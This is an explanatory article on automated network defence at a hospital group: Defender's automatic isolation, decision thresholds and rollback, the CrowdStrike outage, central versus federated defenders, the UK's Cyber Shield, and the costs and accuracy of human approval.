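The second row can have a high cap because a faulty signature is unlikely to produce that evidence. In a real infection, each new victim has usually been in contact with an earlier one, and the number of victims grows over time. A faulty signature matches laptops as they download the update, in an order unrelated to which machines they connect to. Software can compare the two patterns in seconds. The second kind of evidence must come from a different source, since two detectors that received the same faulty update could make the same mistake.

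The hospital can also slow the infection without isolating any machines. If its laptops rarely need to connect directly to one another, blocking those connections everywhere causes little disruption and removes one of the main ways an infection spreads. This gives a person time to look at the 51st laptop.

### Automatic containment in Microsoft Defender

Microsoft Defender's automatic attack disruption acts without approval. It combines signals from machines, accounts, email and online applications into an incident, identifies the machines and accounts that the attacker seems to control, and contains them. Microsoft contrasts this approach with blocking based on a single sign of compromise.

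Microsoft says it requires a confidence level of at least 99% for containment, based on data from real use. By confidence it means precision, the share of a detector's findings that are correct. Microsoft first runs new detectors in audit mode, then releases them gradually.

The 99% precision figure is hard to compare with the 1% threshold for a laptop, because a threshold is the lowest acceptable probability for a single decision, while precision is an average over many decisions, some much less certain than others. But the gap is so wide that the software probably leaves alone many laptops that the formula would isolate. That is a reasonable choice for a company whose mistakes can affect thousands of customers, though precision doesn't measure how many attacks the software fails to stop.

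The share of isolations that are correct across all customers doesn't show how often the software will be wrong at a particular hospital. *Defender's Auto-Isolate Preview* (2026), an independent analysis by trackr.live, gives this as its main caution and adds that Microsoft has not published overall false-positive rates. Suppose the software makes 99 correct isolations for every wrong one across all customers. A customer with a tenth as many attacks as average, but the same amount of odd but harmless activity, would get 9.9 correct isolations for every wrong one, so about 91% of its isolations would be correct.

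The software can take several actions, which suit different situations:

- **Contain a device:** other protected machines refuse to communicate with the suspect one. This works even if the suspect machine has no Microsoft software on it, as is often true of medical equipment.
- **Isolate a device:** software on the suspect machine blocks nearly all of its own traffic. This still works when a laptop is in a café with no protected machines nearby. In May 2026 Microsoft introduced the automatic version as a preview, for staff workstations only.
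- **Disable or contain a user:** the software suspends the account, or limits what it can do on protected machines.
- **Contain an address:** protected machines block a network address that the attacker is using.

Microsoft describes how Defender isolated a machine at QNET, a direct-selling company. Two detection engines raised alerts at 09:23:20, after a malicious file had used a legitimate Windows tool to run code from the internet. Defender decided to isolate the machine at 09:25:02 and finished at 09:25:28, 128 seconds after the first alerts. It spent most of that time reaching the decision, and the isolation itself took 12 seconds. The attack began before the alerts, since Microsoft's timeline puts the opening of the file between 08:30 and 09:22. Microsoft chose this example, so it shows that the software can work quickly but not how often it does.

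Customers can exclude particular accounts, groups of devices and network addresses from automatic containment, though Microsoft's *Exclude assets from automated responses in automatic attack disruption* advises against doing so. According to Microsoft, attack disruption can contain devices without approval even if their group has a "semi" automation level, which requires approval for some or all repairs. To prevent this, an administrator has to choose "no automated response", which also turns off automated investigation for the group.

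A customer can opt out of automatic actions completely by opening a support case, and will still receive the alerts. According to Microsoft's *Details and results of an automatic attack disruption action*, staff can release a device or re-enable an account after an automatic action, either from the incident's page or from a central list of actions.

### Actions that expire

When a person isolates a machine in Microsoft's system, it stays isolated until someone releases it, as Attic Security warns its customers. Automatic isolation ends after a set period, according to iTnews' *Microsoft trials automatic device isolation from network in Defender for Endpoint*, and staff can end it sooner.

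Setting isolation to expire automatically limits the cost of mistakes that nobody notices. If the £200 cost of wrongly isolating a laptop is for an eight-hour day without it, a two-hour limit cuts the cost to £50 and the threshold from 1% to 0.25%. But an intruder may still be there when the isolation ends. If nobody checks the laptop in time in half of the real cases, and the intruder then does all the damage that isolation was meant to prevent, L (the average loss that isolation prevents) falls to £10,000 and the threshold is 0.5%.

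The time limit therefore has to suit how long alerts wait in the SOC's queue. At the hospital group, where alerts can wait for days, a two-hour isolation would nearly always end before anyone looked at the alert. The group could move isolated machines to the front of the queue, or let the software renew an isolation when it has new evidence. Renewing it on the original evidence would defeat the purpose of the time limit.

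### Rollback that someone has tested

An action may not be reversible even if the software has a release button. Citing Microsoft's documentation, trackr.live reports several problems with isolation. A laptop that sends all its traffic through a company VPN (an encrypted link to the office) may lose contact with Microsoft's service once isolated, and so may not receive the order to reconnect. Microsoft provides a script for releasing an unresponsive machine, but it works only on sufficiently updated versions of Windows. On Macs and Linux machines, the user gets no notice of the isolation and is likely to report a broken network to a help desk that doesn't know the cause.

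If releasing a laptop from isolation by hand takes five minutes, releasing 2,000 takes 167 hours, or about three working days for a team of seven. The hospital should measure the actual time in a rehearsal. It could isolate a few laptops of each type, including some that staff use at home, and time how long they take to return to normal.

Other software may also reverse an action too early. Microsoft gives the example of a program that regularly makes sure all current employees have working accounts. It could re-enable a compromised account while the attack is still going on.

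Even a perfect rollback restores only the system. A surgeon who went an hour without a patient's scans has still lost that hour, so C should include it from the start.

### Protecting systems that must keep running

Some machines are too important to isolate automatically. Early versions of Microsoft's software avoided containing machines critical to the network, according to an announcement reposted by D365Hub. For servers with certain roles, such as managing accounts or looking up network addresses, the software now blocks only specific types of traffic in specific directions, so that essential functions keep running. This works only if critical machines are labeled as such, and trackr.live recommends checking those labels before turning on automatic isolation.

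trackr.live also argues that the SOC shouldn't draw up the list of exclusions alone, because it takes knowledge of the business to decide who can't tolerate a wrongful isolation. Sasha Slankamenac, quoted by IT-Online, similarly wants an organisation's leaders to decide which processes can tolerate immediate action. He suggests they accept that perhaps 1% or 2% of such actions will be mistakes that someone has to reverse. His advice to limit an agent's permissions matters here too. A language model will probably follow an instruction never to disable an administrator's account, but it certainly can't disable the account if it lacks the permission to do so.

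A list of the machines that the software won't isolate automatically is valuable to an intruder, so those machines still need other defenses. The hospital can let the software use milder responses on its excluded servers, such as blocking their internet connections, and have it alert someone immediately when it would otherwise have isolated one.

### Provoking a defender into harming its own users

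An attacker can turn an automatic defense against the people it protects simply by entering wrong passwords. If a hospital disables an account after ten failed logins, anyone with a list of 200 doctors' usernames can lock them all out with 2,000 guesses, without breaking into anything. Slowing down the guesses or asking for a second proof of identity would protect the accounts without letting a stranger keep doctors from working.

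Attackers can sometimes abuse isolation in the same way. Suppose an attacker emails 1,000 employees a picture stored at an address known to belong to criminals, and their email programs load it automatically. A detector then reports that all their laptops have contacted a malicious address. If the defender isolates every laptop, it does £200,000 of damage.

A cap of 50 limits this loss to £10,000, but once the false alarms have used up the cap, the attacker can spread a real infection while the defender waits for a person. This is another reason for separate caps. If laptops that have only contacted a bad address have their own cap, they can't use up the larger one for laptops that are encrypting files.

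It helps to consider what an attacker would need to fake each piece of evidence. Anyone on the internet can send an email or type a wrong password, but making a laptop encrypt its own files requires control of a program on that laptop. Isolating the laptop is therefore right even if the attacker staged the evidence. This reasoning is less reliable for important servers, because an intruder with limited access to a server might willingly lose that access if the hospital responded by disconnecting the server for everyone.

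### The NCSC's riskiness framework

In September 2026 Dave Chismon, chief technology officer for architecture at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), discussed the limits on automated defence in NCSC's *One does not simply defend agentically*. He starts from the security researcher Halvar Flake's maxim that attackers' problems are technical while defenders' problems are political. Attackers can break things on other people's networks, but a defender has to persuade the owners of each system that an automated change won't harm them. Chismon therefore expects that automated defence may struggle to keep up with AI-enabled attacks, as ITPro's *NCSC talks up agents for cyber defense* reports.

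The NCSC's answer is a framework for estimating the "riskiness" of a defensive action, so that organisations can find the least risky actions and automate those. These are often tasks that advise a person instead of changing a system directly. Donald McFarlane of the security company Xcape, quoted by Global Security Mag, lists five factors:

- **potency**, or how strongly the action affects a system
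- **scope**, or how many systems it affects
- **criticality**, or how important they are
- **rollout confidence**, or how sure the organisation is that the change will work as intended
- **recoverability**, or how easily the organisation can undo it

(The explanations are a plain reading of the terms, which McFarlane doesn't define.)

Deleting one copy of a phishing email would score well on all five criteria. Adding a firewall rule at every hospital site might be just as easy to undo, but it would affect many important systems, and few people could confidently predict all the consequences.

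The five factors mostly describe C in the threshold formula. None of them concerns the strength of the evidence or the damage an intruder could do. The framework can therefore help an organisation decide which actions software may take, but the organisation still needs something like the formula to decide when the software should take them.

Jacob Krell of Suzu Labs, also quoted by Global Security Mag, proposes a similar division. Organisations would approve classes of low-risk, reversible actions in advance, each with a clear owner and a tested rollback. Changes with broad or uncertain effects would still need human approval.

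All of this depends on knowing that an action really is low-risk, and Chismon says more research is needed on how to prove it. One of his examples is using AI to analyse traffic logs and show conclusively that an organisation knows every route by which its users connect. The organisation could then safely block all other routes.

The hospital can't be sure from logs alone that blocking a connection is harmless, because logs record only past activity. A job that runs once a year has only about a 25% chance of falling within any 90-day period, so 90 days of logs would probably not show the connection it needs. Emergency systems are even easier to miss, since a backup link between two hospitals may carry no traffic for years and then become essential in a fire.

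Chismon's other example is to have AI examine a program's code to find every network connection the program could ever make. This could reveal the yearly job and the emergency link before they run. No method can determine exactly what every possible program will do, but an analysis can still avoid missing any connections if it includes some that the program will never make. The defender must then leave more connections open than necessary, and an intruder may be able to use the extra ones. The hospital would also have to repeat the analysis whenever an update or a change of settings altered what the program could do.

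## One central defender or many local ones

The hospital group could give one program the authority to act at all five sites, or leave that authority with each site. In central defence, a single controller monitors events and acts on machines at every site. In independent local defence, each site runs its own defender, which monitors and acts on only that site's machines. In federated defence, local defenders share information, but each system's owner keeps authority over actions.

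### One intrusion at three sites

Suppose an intruder has stolen the account of a company that maintains scanners at three of the sites, North, East and West. At 09:00 the intruder uses the account to log in at North from an unfamiliar address. At 11:00 the intruder opens a folder at East that scanner engineers rarely need, and at 13:00 connects to a backup server at West. The intruder plans to encrypt files at all three sites that evening.

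Before any of these signs appeared, the chance that an intruder had the account was 0.1%, or odds of 1 to 999. Each sign is ten times as common when an intruder has the account as when its owner does.

| Signs considered | Odds | Probability that the account is stolen |
|---|---|---|
| One | 10 to 999 | 1% |
| Two | 100 to 999 | 9% |
| All three | 1,000 to 999 | 50% |

Disabling the account costs each site £10,000 in delayed maintenance if the account is harmless, and prevents £50,000 of damage if it is stolen. By the threshold formula, a site should disable the account when the probability that it is stolen is above 17%.

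With independent defenders, each site sees only one sign and stays at 1%, so none acts on the sign alone. A site might still find the intruder through its ordinary checks. Each site has a fifth of the group's alerts and checks, so it can investigate 60 of about 202 alerts. If a check catches 80% of intrusions, each site has a 24% chance of finding this one. The chance that at least one site finds it is 56%, but that site would disable the account only on its own machines. The chance that all three find it is about 1 in 70.

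A central defender sees all three signs, reaches 50% at 13:00 and can disable the account everywhere within a couple of minutes. Federated defenders that exchange reports also reach 50% at 13:00. But suppose each site's owner wants its own staff to confirm before the software disables a supplier's account, and confirmation takes half an hour.

The delay is useful if the judgement is wrong. Perhaps the company has moved offices and its engineer is upgrading scanners at all three sites, which requires an unusual folder and a backup beforehand. One harmless cause then explains all three signs, so multiplying by ten three times was a mistake. The central defender has no record of the upgrade, but the person at East who booked the engineer does. Suppose someone at one of the sites recognises a legitimate visit 80% of the time and tells the others.

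| Arrangement | Probability it works from | When it disables the account | Average cost if the account is harmless |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central | 50% | 13:02, at all three sites | £30,000 |
| Independent | 1% | Only where an ordinary check finds the intruder | None |
| Federated | 50% | 13:30, after staff confirm | £6,000 |

At 50%, the central defender's possible mistake costs £15,000 on average, and the federated defenders' costs £3,000 plus whatever damage the intruder does during the half-hour. Federated defence is therefore cheaper if the delay costs less than £8,000 at each site. That is the case if the intruder waits until evening, but probably not if they start encrypting at 13:05. The independent defenders avoid the false alarm, but they are likely to miss an intruder, so they lose £57,000 on average.

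A central defender could also call the sites before acting. It would then have the same delay as local defenders and much of the same knowledge of each site, and the remaining difference would be whether a site can refuse the action.

### What centralisation gains and what it puts at risk

A central defender can also move checks between sites. Suppose eight of the day's ten real alerts come from North. Five independent sites with 60 checks each would reach about three of the ten. If a central defender noticed the first finds at North and moved 180 of the 300 checks there, it would reach about seven. (An intruder who knew this could make noise at North before attacking West, so West should keep some checks of its own.)

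A single policy also closes gaps between sites. If North disables a stolen account and East doesn't, the intruder can carry on from East. A group with five sets of rules is likely to have one set out of date, and an intruder only needs to find that one.

The main security argument against centralisation is that a program with authority over 10,000 machines is an attractive target. Suppose an attacker has a 1% chance each year of taking over any given defender, central or local. The average loss is 100 machines a year whether one defender protects all 10,000 or five protect 2,000 each. But the central defender loses all 10,000 machines about once a century, whereas five truly independent defenders would almost never all be taken over in the same year. The difference matters to a hospital group because patients from one closed hospital can go to the other four.

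That argument assumes that each site protects its defender as well as a central team would. If the local defenders each had a 3% chance of failing, the group would lose three times as many machines on average, and would have to decide whether avoiding a total failure was worth the extra losses. The argument also assumes that the five defenders fail independently, but five copies of one vendor's software can share a flaw or receive the same bad update at the same time.

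### The CrowdStrike outage

CrowdStrike sells security software that runs on customers' machines and receives frequent updates about new attack techniques. At 04:09 UTC on 19 July 2024 the company released one of these updates, and Windows machines that received it began to crash. CrowdStrike withdrew the update 78 minutes later. Many machines crashed again each time they started, so staff had to go to them and delete the faulty file by hand. Microsoft estimated the next day that the update had affected 8.5 million Windows machines, less than 1% of the total.

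CrowdStrike's root-cause analysis, published in August 2024, traced the crash to an update containing detection rules with 21 fields, when the software on customers' machines supplied only 20 values to compare with them. Earlier rules in this format accepted anything in the last field, so the 21st value had never been needed, in use or in testing. One of the new rules did need it, so the software tried to read a value that didn't exist. Because the software ran in the core of Windows, this crashed the whole machine. CrowdStrike's checking program had approved the update because it was built on the false assumption that all 21 values would be available.

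The cause was a faulty update, not an AI's decision that the 8.5 million machines were compromised. The incident is still strong evidence about central control, because it shows how far one supplier's error can spread when nothing stops it.

The affected organisations had separate owners and security teams. Some had chosen to run an older version of CrowdStrike's program in case the newest had problems, but that setting didn't apply to updates of this kind, which went to everyone at once. Local authority therefore protects an organisation from a central mistake only if it covers every way the centre can change a machine.

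CrowdStrike responded by releasing such updates in stages, with checks before each wider release, and by giving customers more control over when and where they are installed. It also made the software check that a value exists before reading it. In June 2025 Microsoft announced that security companies in its antivirus partner programme must release updates gradually and monitor them for harm.

If the July update had gone to 1% of the machines first and been stopped there, about 85,000 would have crashed instead of 8.5 million. But the other 99% would wait longer for protection, which matters when an update describes an attack already under way. The hospital group could start with 20 varied machines at each site. Starting with one whole site would put that site at greater risk and might miss a fault that affects only equipment used elsewhere.

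Changes to an AI defender, including a new model or a new line in an agent's instructions, also need to be rolled out in stages. This is harder because a crash is obvious within minutes, but it may take days to notice that a defender has become slightly too quick to disable accounts.

### What local defenders tell each other

Federated defence depends on what the local defenders communicate. Singh, Rathbun and colleagues (2024), in *Hierarchical Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning for Cyber Network Defense*, trained five defenders on CAGE 4, a simulated network with seven defended zones of 4 to 16 machines each. Each defender sees only its own zones, but all five receive the same reward, based on the state of the whole network.

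A shared reward gives the defenders a common aim, but it makes learning harder. One defender can lose points for an intrusion in a zone it could neither see nor protect, which gives it no useful information about its own actions. Singh and colleagues address this by training a separate "critic" for each defender, a network that learns to estimate future reward from that defender's zones alone. Every defender still receives the shared reward, but events in other zones no longer bias its critic's estimates.

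A single controller replacing the team of five defenders would have billions of combinations of actions to consider at every step. Singh and colleagues report that each defender has between 92 and 242 possible actions. Their method reduces each defender's choice by having one learned policy pick the kind of action, such as investigating or recovering a machine, and another pick the machine.

The simulator's figures also give a rough estimate of how much sharing alerts could help. A simulated intruder can scan a machine's services quickly, with a 75% chance of raising an alert, or stealthily, which takes three times as long but has a 25% chance. If the intruder makes one stealthy scan in each of three defenders' zones, each defender has a 25% chance of seeing an alert. If the three share their alerts, each has a 58% chance of learning of at least one. But they would also share false alarms,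 so the gain depends on how well they combine the reports.

If the sites reported only their conclusions, they would lose most of the benefit of sharing. In the scanner case, suppose each site reported an account to the others only after its own estimate passed 17%. North, East and West would each be at 1%, so none would report it. A vote would also fail, because each site would be below the threshold, and so would an average, because the average of three 1% estimates is 1%.

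The sites need to share the strength of each new piece of evidence, which here is a factor of ten. If they share their odds instead, the right way to combine them is

combined odds = (North's odds × East's odds × West's odds) ÷ (starting odds)²

Each site's odds already include the starting odds of 1 to 999. Multiplying the three sites' odds therefore counts the starting odds three times, and the division removes the two extra copies. With odds of 10 to 999 at each site, the formula gives 1,000 to 999, or 50%, as before. A report should also identify the original record it is based on, so that the same evidence isn't counted twice, but it doesn't need to include patient data.

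### When one defender is wrong or compromised

A defender that trusts every report can be misled by one unreliable site. Suppose the intruder in the scanner case has also taken over North's defender. If North reports a factor of 0.001 instead of 10, as though it had cleared the account, the combined probability falls from 50% to 0.01%. The intruder could also get the other sites to disable a healthy account by reporting a false factor of 10,000, which would raise the account's probability from 0.1% to 91%.

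Digital signatures don't solve this, because they prove which defender sent a report, not whether it is true. A simple precaution is to limit how much a report from another defender can count. If East and West accept only factors between 1 and 10, North's false clearance leaves the account at 9%, which isn't enough to disable it but probably justifies a check. North's false accusation against the healthy account raises that account only to 1%.

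The limit is a drawback when North is honest and certain. If North's staff catch the intruder copying files, a factor of 10,000 may be right, but East and West would treat it as 10 and wait. North can avoid this delay by sending evidence the others can test themselves, such as the malicious program or the address it contacts.

Another possibility is to take the middle of the three reported factors and treat it as though all three sites had reported it. One false report makes little difference when all three have seen something. But this rule would ignore an intruder who was obvious at North and had not yet reached East or West, which is when a warning would be most useful.

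Disconnecting a compromised defender may come too late to undo its effects, because honest agents can keep relaying its false evidence, as in *When Truth Is Distributed*. The remaining sites would have to find and recalculate every estimate that used North's reports, which they can do only if they recorded where each factor came from.

### When the owners' interests differ

The CAGE 4 defenders share one reward, but separate organisations don't. Suppose one organisation, North, has a server that an intruder could use to reach another, East. Wrongly isolating the server would cost North £500,000. If the server is compromised, isolating it would save North £100,000 and East £1,000,000.

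If North considers only its own losses, it should isolate the server when the probability of compromise is above 83%. If it also counts East's losses, the threshold is 31%. At a probability of 50%, leaving the server running is therefore better for North, but isolating it is better for the group. Better information doesn't resolve this conflict, because both sites agree about the probability.

A hospital group can resolve it with a common rule and a shared budget that compensates North. Separate companies would need contracts, regulation or a public authority that could require action, and each of these takes away some of the control that federated defence is meant to leave with owners. Defending a whole country this way requires deciding how much control owners should give up.

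### The UK's Cyber Shield

The UK government is attempting something of this kind with Cyber Shield. Security minister Dan Jarvis announced the idea in April 2026 and called it a "generational endeavour", according to Computer Weekly's *UK to build ‘national cyber shield’ to protect against AI cyber threats*. SecurityWeek reports that Anne Keast-Butler, director of the signals intelligence agency GCHQ, said in a lecture on 27 May that her agency had developed a blueprint. GCHQ planned to have the system running within five years, according to Computer Weekly's *National cyber shield could be ready in five years*.

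The NCSC, which is part of GCHQ, published more detail on 7 July. It described "red" agents that look for weaknesses in systems and "blue" agents that defend those systems in real time. Muncaster (2026), in *NCSC Touts National Scale, AI-Powered “Cyber Shield” for Defense*, and ITPro's *The NCSC wants to build an AI-powered 'Cyber Shield'* set out the six functions that the NCSC considers necessary:

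- AI that is reliable and explainable enough for owners to let it make significant changes to live systems
- federated agents that can identify, trust and communicate with one another
- automatic discovery and mitigation of vulnerabilities, on a scale beyond what people could manage
- real-time sharing between organisations, so that one can detect and contain what another has seen
- national scanning of important UK internet addresses for exposed weaknesses
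- automated national countermeasures, such as blocking known malicious domains and networks

These functions are at very different stages. The Record's *Britain plans to build autonomous AI 'Cyber Shield' to defend nation* reports that automated scanning of British networks already exists in some form, but fully autonomous repair does not. The NCSC acknowledged that some functions need significant research progress. It planned to start with network defenders in government and critical sectors and move to commercial products later, but it gave no timetable in July.

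The NCSC's plans emphasise owners' control. Conventus Law's *UK National Cyber Security Centre calls for input* describes agents that work under their owners' control and authority, inside and outside government, and collaborate across organisational boundaries. But Computer Weekly's *Cyber field doubts promise of Cyber Shield* describes agents that could run national operations either on behalf of the UK or under the authority of individual organisations. It adds that government bodies or regulators, as well as owners, might set limits on the agents. These descriptions are compatible, but they leave unclear whose decision would stand if an owner and the government disagreed.

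The choice matters most for national blocking. Suppose the NCSC adds 1,000 domains a day to a blocklist and 99.9% of them are malicious. Even with that excellent record, the list blocks one legitimate domain a day. If internet providers enforce the list for everyone, the hospital may lose contact with an outside laboratory and have no way to restore it. If the NCSC instead sends the list to each owner's defender, the hospital can make an exception for the laboratory, but an organisation that ignores the list remains exposed.

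The NCSC's Early Warning service is an existing example of the advisory version. It matches signs of trouble to the organisations they concern and leaves those organisations to act. According to techUK, it sent more than 50 million events in 12 months, or about 137,000 a day, and enrolment rose by 52%. These figures show that sharing on a national scale is feasible, but not how many recipients acted on the information.

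### Progress by late 2026

The NCSC's *Cyber Shield* (2026) describes Cyber Shield as a programme to build agentic detection, analysis and response. The programme was still under development when the NCSC published its Annual Review in November 2026, but the division of work was clearer by then. According to a summary by techUK, an industry body, the NCSC provides the core platform and data, and industry builds the defensive tools. The arrangement is partly central, since an error in the shared platform or data could affect many companies' tools. techUK also said it was still seeking clarity on how its members could take part.

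The 2026 Budget provided £60 million for a first phase, according to Professional Security's *Budget comments*. That includes a £25 million fund for innovation in AI and cyber security and early work on a regulatory "sandbox" to help companies deploy new tools. Another £70 million goes to a separate centre, NERV, to help the NCSC understand and reduce the country's exposure to attack. Galbraith (2026) argues in *UK’s £130M cybersecurity push faces a readiness problem* that the success of the two programmes depends on execution as well as technology.

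### Objections and the NCSC's response

Several people in the security industry welcomed Cyber Shield but doubted that organisations are ready for it. Michael Adjej of the security company Illumio told Computer Weekly that old infrastructure and slow patching would keep defence from operating at machine speed. He also warned that the agents could amplify existing weaknesses unless the programme settles how to manage identity, data quality and governance. His point about speed applies more to repairs than to containment. An agent can block a connection to an old scanner in seconds, even if the hospital needs months to replace its software.

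Michael Jepson of CybaVerse, a security testing company, thinks the programme may be aimed at the wrong problem. He argues that the organisations suffering breaches today mostly fail at basics such as strong passwords, a second proof of identity at login and correct settings, and that an AI agent wouldn't flag many of these failures. The Annual Review supports his first point. According to techUK, it found that most successful attacks still exploit known vulnerabilities, weak credentials and social engineering. His claim about AI agents seems too pessimistic, because an agent with access to a hospital's account settings could easily list every account that lacks a second proof of identity, although getting someone to fix them is harder.

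Kevin Marriott of the training company Immersive said that if a national scanner finds thousands of weaknesses, someone has to rank and resolve them, or they will "disappear into the abyss". The government's trial of AI code review, where validation was the bottleneck, suggests that he is right to worry. Marriott also told Professional Security that moving towards "ungoverned AI" without clear oversight would not be progress.

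Pete Luban of AttackIQ, which tests companies' defences, said the biggest challenge is getting government, critical infrastructure and private companies to share intelligence in a form that others can trust and act on. Rik Ferguson of Forescout listed clear accountability for automated decisions as one of the conditions for success. In the laboratory example, the hospital would need to know in advance who could lift the block and who would pay for the disruption.

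The NCSC conceded part of this from the start. Peter Haigh, its deputy chief technology officer, wrote in the July announcement that Cyber Shield "faces significant delivery challenges" and that government could not develop or operate it alone. In a September post on riskiness, which ITPro covered, Dave Chismon wrote that the NCSC expected to publish a "problem book" on AI for cyber defence soon. He also told organisations not to wait for agentic defence to protect them and to keep improving their security by traditional means, which largely concedes Jepson's point about the basics.

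Neither statement specifies the limits of the agents' authority. After the Budget, James Mackay of the training company MetaCompliance observed that nobody outside the programme yet knew when the tools would be deployed or how much they would do without human oversight.

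## Where people decide and what they can review

The hospital group can let its defender act alone, let it act while somebody watches, or make it ask first. The NCSC used the standard names for these arrangements in advice of August 2026, as Turner reports in *NCSC Publishes Interim Guidance on Agentic AI Security*. At the hospital they might look like this:

- **Human in the loop:** a person approves each action before it happens. The defender asks a manager before it cuts off a site.
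- **Human on the loop:** a person watches and can intervene. The defender isolates a laptop, and an analyst who disagrees can release it.
- **Human out of the loop:** nobody reviews actions as they happen. The defender deletes copies of a phishing email, and staff look into it only if someone complains.

A person on the loop usually has to undo a mistake because there is too little time to stop it. In the QNET case, Microsoft's software finished isolating the machine 26 seconds after deciding to, which would hardly have given an analyst time to read the decision. This arrangement therefore suits actions that people can easily reverse.

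### What approval costs in staff and time

If a person has to rule on each of the hospital's 1,010 daily alerts and spends six minutes on each, the work takes 101 hours a day, or nearly 13 eight-hour shifts. Six minutes is optimistic. At ten minutes each, the low end of the *SherAgent* range for a high-severity alert, the work would fill 21 shifts.

If people approve only the 40 most consequential actions of the day, such as isolating a server or disabling an administrator's account, they can spend 15 minutes on each and finish in 10 hours. At £100 an hour, this costs £1,000 a day instead of £10,100.

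But somebody has to be on duty for all 24 hours to do those 10 hours of work, because a request can come at any time. Keeping one approver on duty around the clock takes 168 hours a week, which is more than four full-time jobs before holidays and sickness. The approver on duty would be busy 42% of the time. If requests arrived at random, each would wait an average of about 5 minutes while the approver finished earlier ones, so the defender would get its answer after about 20 minutes. But requests come in bunches during an attack. If ten arrive together, the defender gets the last answer after two and a half hours.

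Intruders often move faster than that. CrowdStrike (2026) reported that criminal intruders in 2025 took an average of 29 minutes to get from their first machine to another, an interval it calls the breakout time. The fastest took 27 seconds. CrowdStrike says intruders were 65% faster than in 2024, which implies an earlier average of about 48 minutes. *AI-fuelled cyber attacks hit in minutes, warns CrowdStrike* (Salivio, 2026) mentions one intrusion in which data theft began within four minutes.

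These are CrowdStrike's observations, so they may not represent intrusions in general. The average also doesn't show how many intruders needed less than 20 minutes. The time is measured from when the intruder gets in, not from when the alert appears. If the alert takes 10 minutes to appear and the answer takes another 20, the defender acts a minute after the average intruder has moved on. Software that needed no approval and took 128 seconds, as at QNET, would act with about 17 minutes to spare after the same alert delay.

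### How well people judge alarms

The delay may be worth it if the reviewer can tell a wrong action from a right one. For a long time, most evidence on this came from asking analysts about their work. In *99% False Positives*, Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic (2022) surveyed 20 SOC practitioners and interviewed 21 at seven SOCs, mostly in the UK. In the survey, 18 of the 20 agreed that detecting a possible intrusion and first analysing it requires a human in the loop.

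The 99% in the title is one lead analyst's remark, not a measurement. Alahmadi and colleagues concluded that most of these alarms were "benign triggers", in which a rule correctly matches activity that has a legitimate reason. One company sold furniture called a drop table, and every sale raised an alarm about a database attack because "drop table" is also a command that deletes data. The 49% mentioned earlier were also benign triggers. That figure comes from *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2024), a study of 115 million alerts from one SOC.

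Someone who knows the furniture company can dismiss its alarm at a glance, which is a reason to involve people. But people can fail to act on a correct alarm. Alahmadi and colleagues recount that in the 2013 Target breach, the detection software found the malicious program, and a SOC in Bangalore passed the alarm to another in Minneapolis, which did nothing. The software could have deleted the program automatically, but Target's security staff had turned that function off.

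In *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?*, Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese (2026) measured how accurate analysts are. In April 2025, they gave 12 full-time analysts at one security operations center (SOC) six past alarms from its network. The analysts had 30 minutes and could use their usual tools, but not AI assistance. The toolmaker Hilti paid for part of the research.

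The analysts were right in 60 of 72 cases (83%). An analyst who dismissed every alarm would have been right two-thirds of the time, because four of the six alarms were false. The analysts recognised 41 of 48 false alarms (85%) and 19 of 24 real ones (79%). Three of the 12 analysts dismissed a real alarm about a machine trying to contact an attacker's server. The answer key is also questionable, because the paper counts one alarm as false but describes it as true in a footnote.

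Only 22 of the 72 answers came with a correct reason. In one case, 11 analysts correctly dismissed an alarm that a software developer's work had set off, but only one could explain why. Some explanations of real alarms repeated the alarm's name. Experience and confidence poorly predicted who would explain their answers well. One of the three weakest analysts was highly confident and finished in 18 minutes.

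Moosmann and colleagues acknowledge that some analysts may have known the reason for a decision but expressed it badly. That would still be a problem for a SOC, because a colleague can't check a decision without knowing the reason.

Analysts may judge alerts more accurately when they have more time. Moosmann and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by Kersten and colleagues in which four analysts each judged ten alerts while thinking aloud. They took a median of 10 minutes per alert and got 36 of the 40 judgments right. Three of the four mistakes were on the more complex alerts. The samples are too small, and the alerts too different, to show how much of the improvement came from the extra time.

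### Reviewing a machine's recommendation

Those analysts judged alarms without any advice. A person who approves an AI defender's actions sees a recommendation, often with a fluent explanation, and may accept it without checking, a tendency known as automation bias.

*Bias in the Loop* (2025) studied how people judge AI-generated suggestions and found that their attitudes to AI predicted their success better than demographic factors did. The participants weren't judging security alerts, so the result can't show how many wrong isolations a SOC would approve. It does suggest that a SOC should test individual reviewers instead of assuming they all judge suggestions equally well.

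According to the paper, people's decisions about AI suggestions also become training data for later systems, so if someone wrongly approves isolating a machine, those systems could learn to repeat the mistake.

Relying too much on AI was a central concern for analysts in *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (2026), a qualitative study of 25 SOC practitioners' views on language models. Of the 12 analysts that Moosmann and colleagues tested, five said they used AI but felt unsafe doing so, and the other seven didn't use it.

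None of these studies measured how often analysts catch a language model's mistakes, or whether they work faster with its help. The survey *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026) concludes that the evidence doesn't yet support leaving security-critical decisions entirely to AI. But there is also little evidence that a human reviewer would catch the AI's mistakes.

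### When asking a person is worth the delay

Some people argue that a person should approve every disruptive action, mainly for the sake of accountability. LASR's *Human in the Loop (HITL)*, an article on military AI from a British research laboratory, explains that someone must be responsible if an AI makes a wrong decision, and compares the situation to a doctor interpreting clinical data. (Its full title also calls the human in the loop a "sticking plaster".)

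The earlier threshold formula compared the probability of compromise (p), the cost of a wrongful action (C) and the loss averted (L). Adding four more quantities shows when approval is worthwhile:

- r, the share of wrong actions that the reviewer refuses
- m, the share of right actions that the reviewer refuses by mistake
- D, the damage that an intruder does while the defender waits for an answer
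- T, the cost of the reviewer's time

Asking first is better than acting immediately if

(1 − p) × r × C > p × [m × L + (1 − m) × D] + T

The left side is the disruption the reviewer prevents, and the right side is the damage from wrong refusals and late approvals, plus the reviewer's time.

The table applies this to the laptop and server used earlier, with r at 85% and m at 20%, roughly the rates that Moosmann and colleagues found. It assumes that the intruder does a tenth of the total damage during the wait. A 15-minute review costs £25.

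| Machine | Probability of compromise | Saved by asking | Lost by asking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laptop | 50% | £85 | £2,825 |
| Server | 50% | £212,500 | £140,025 |
| Server | 90% | £42,500 | £252,025 |

Asking about the laptop loses more than 30 times what it saves. For the server, asking is worthwhile at 50% but not at 90%, and the break-even point is about 60%. So requiring a person to approve every disruptive action would lose more than it saves even on some important machines. If a better reviewer mistakenly refused only 5% of right actions, asking about the server would be worthwhile up to about 75%.

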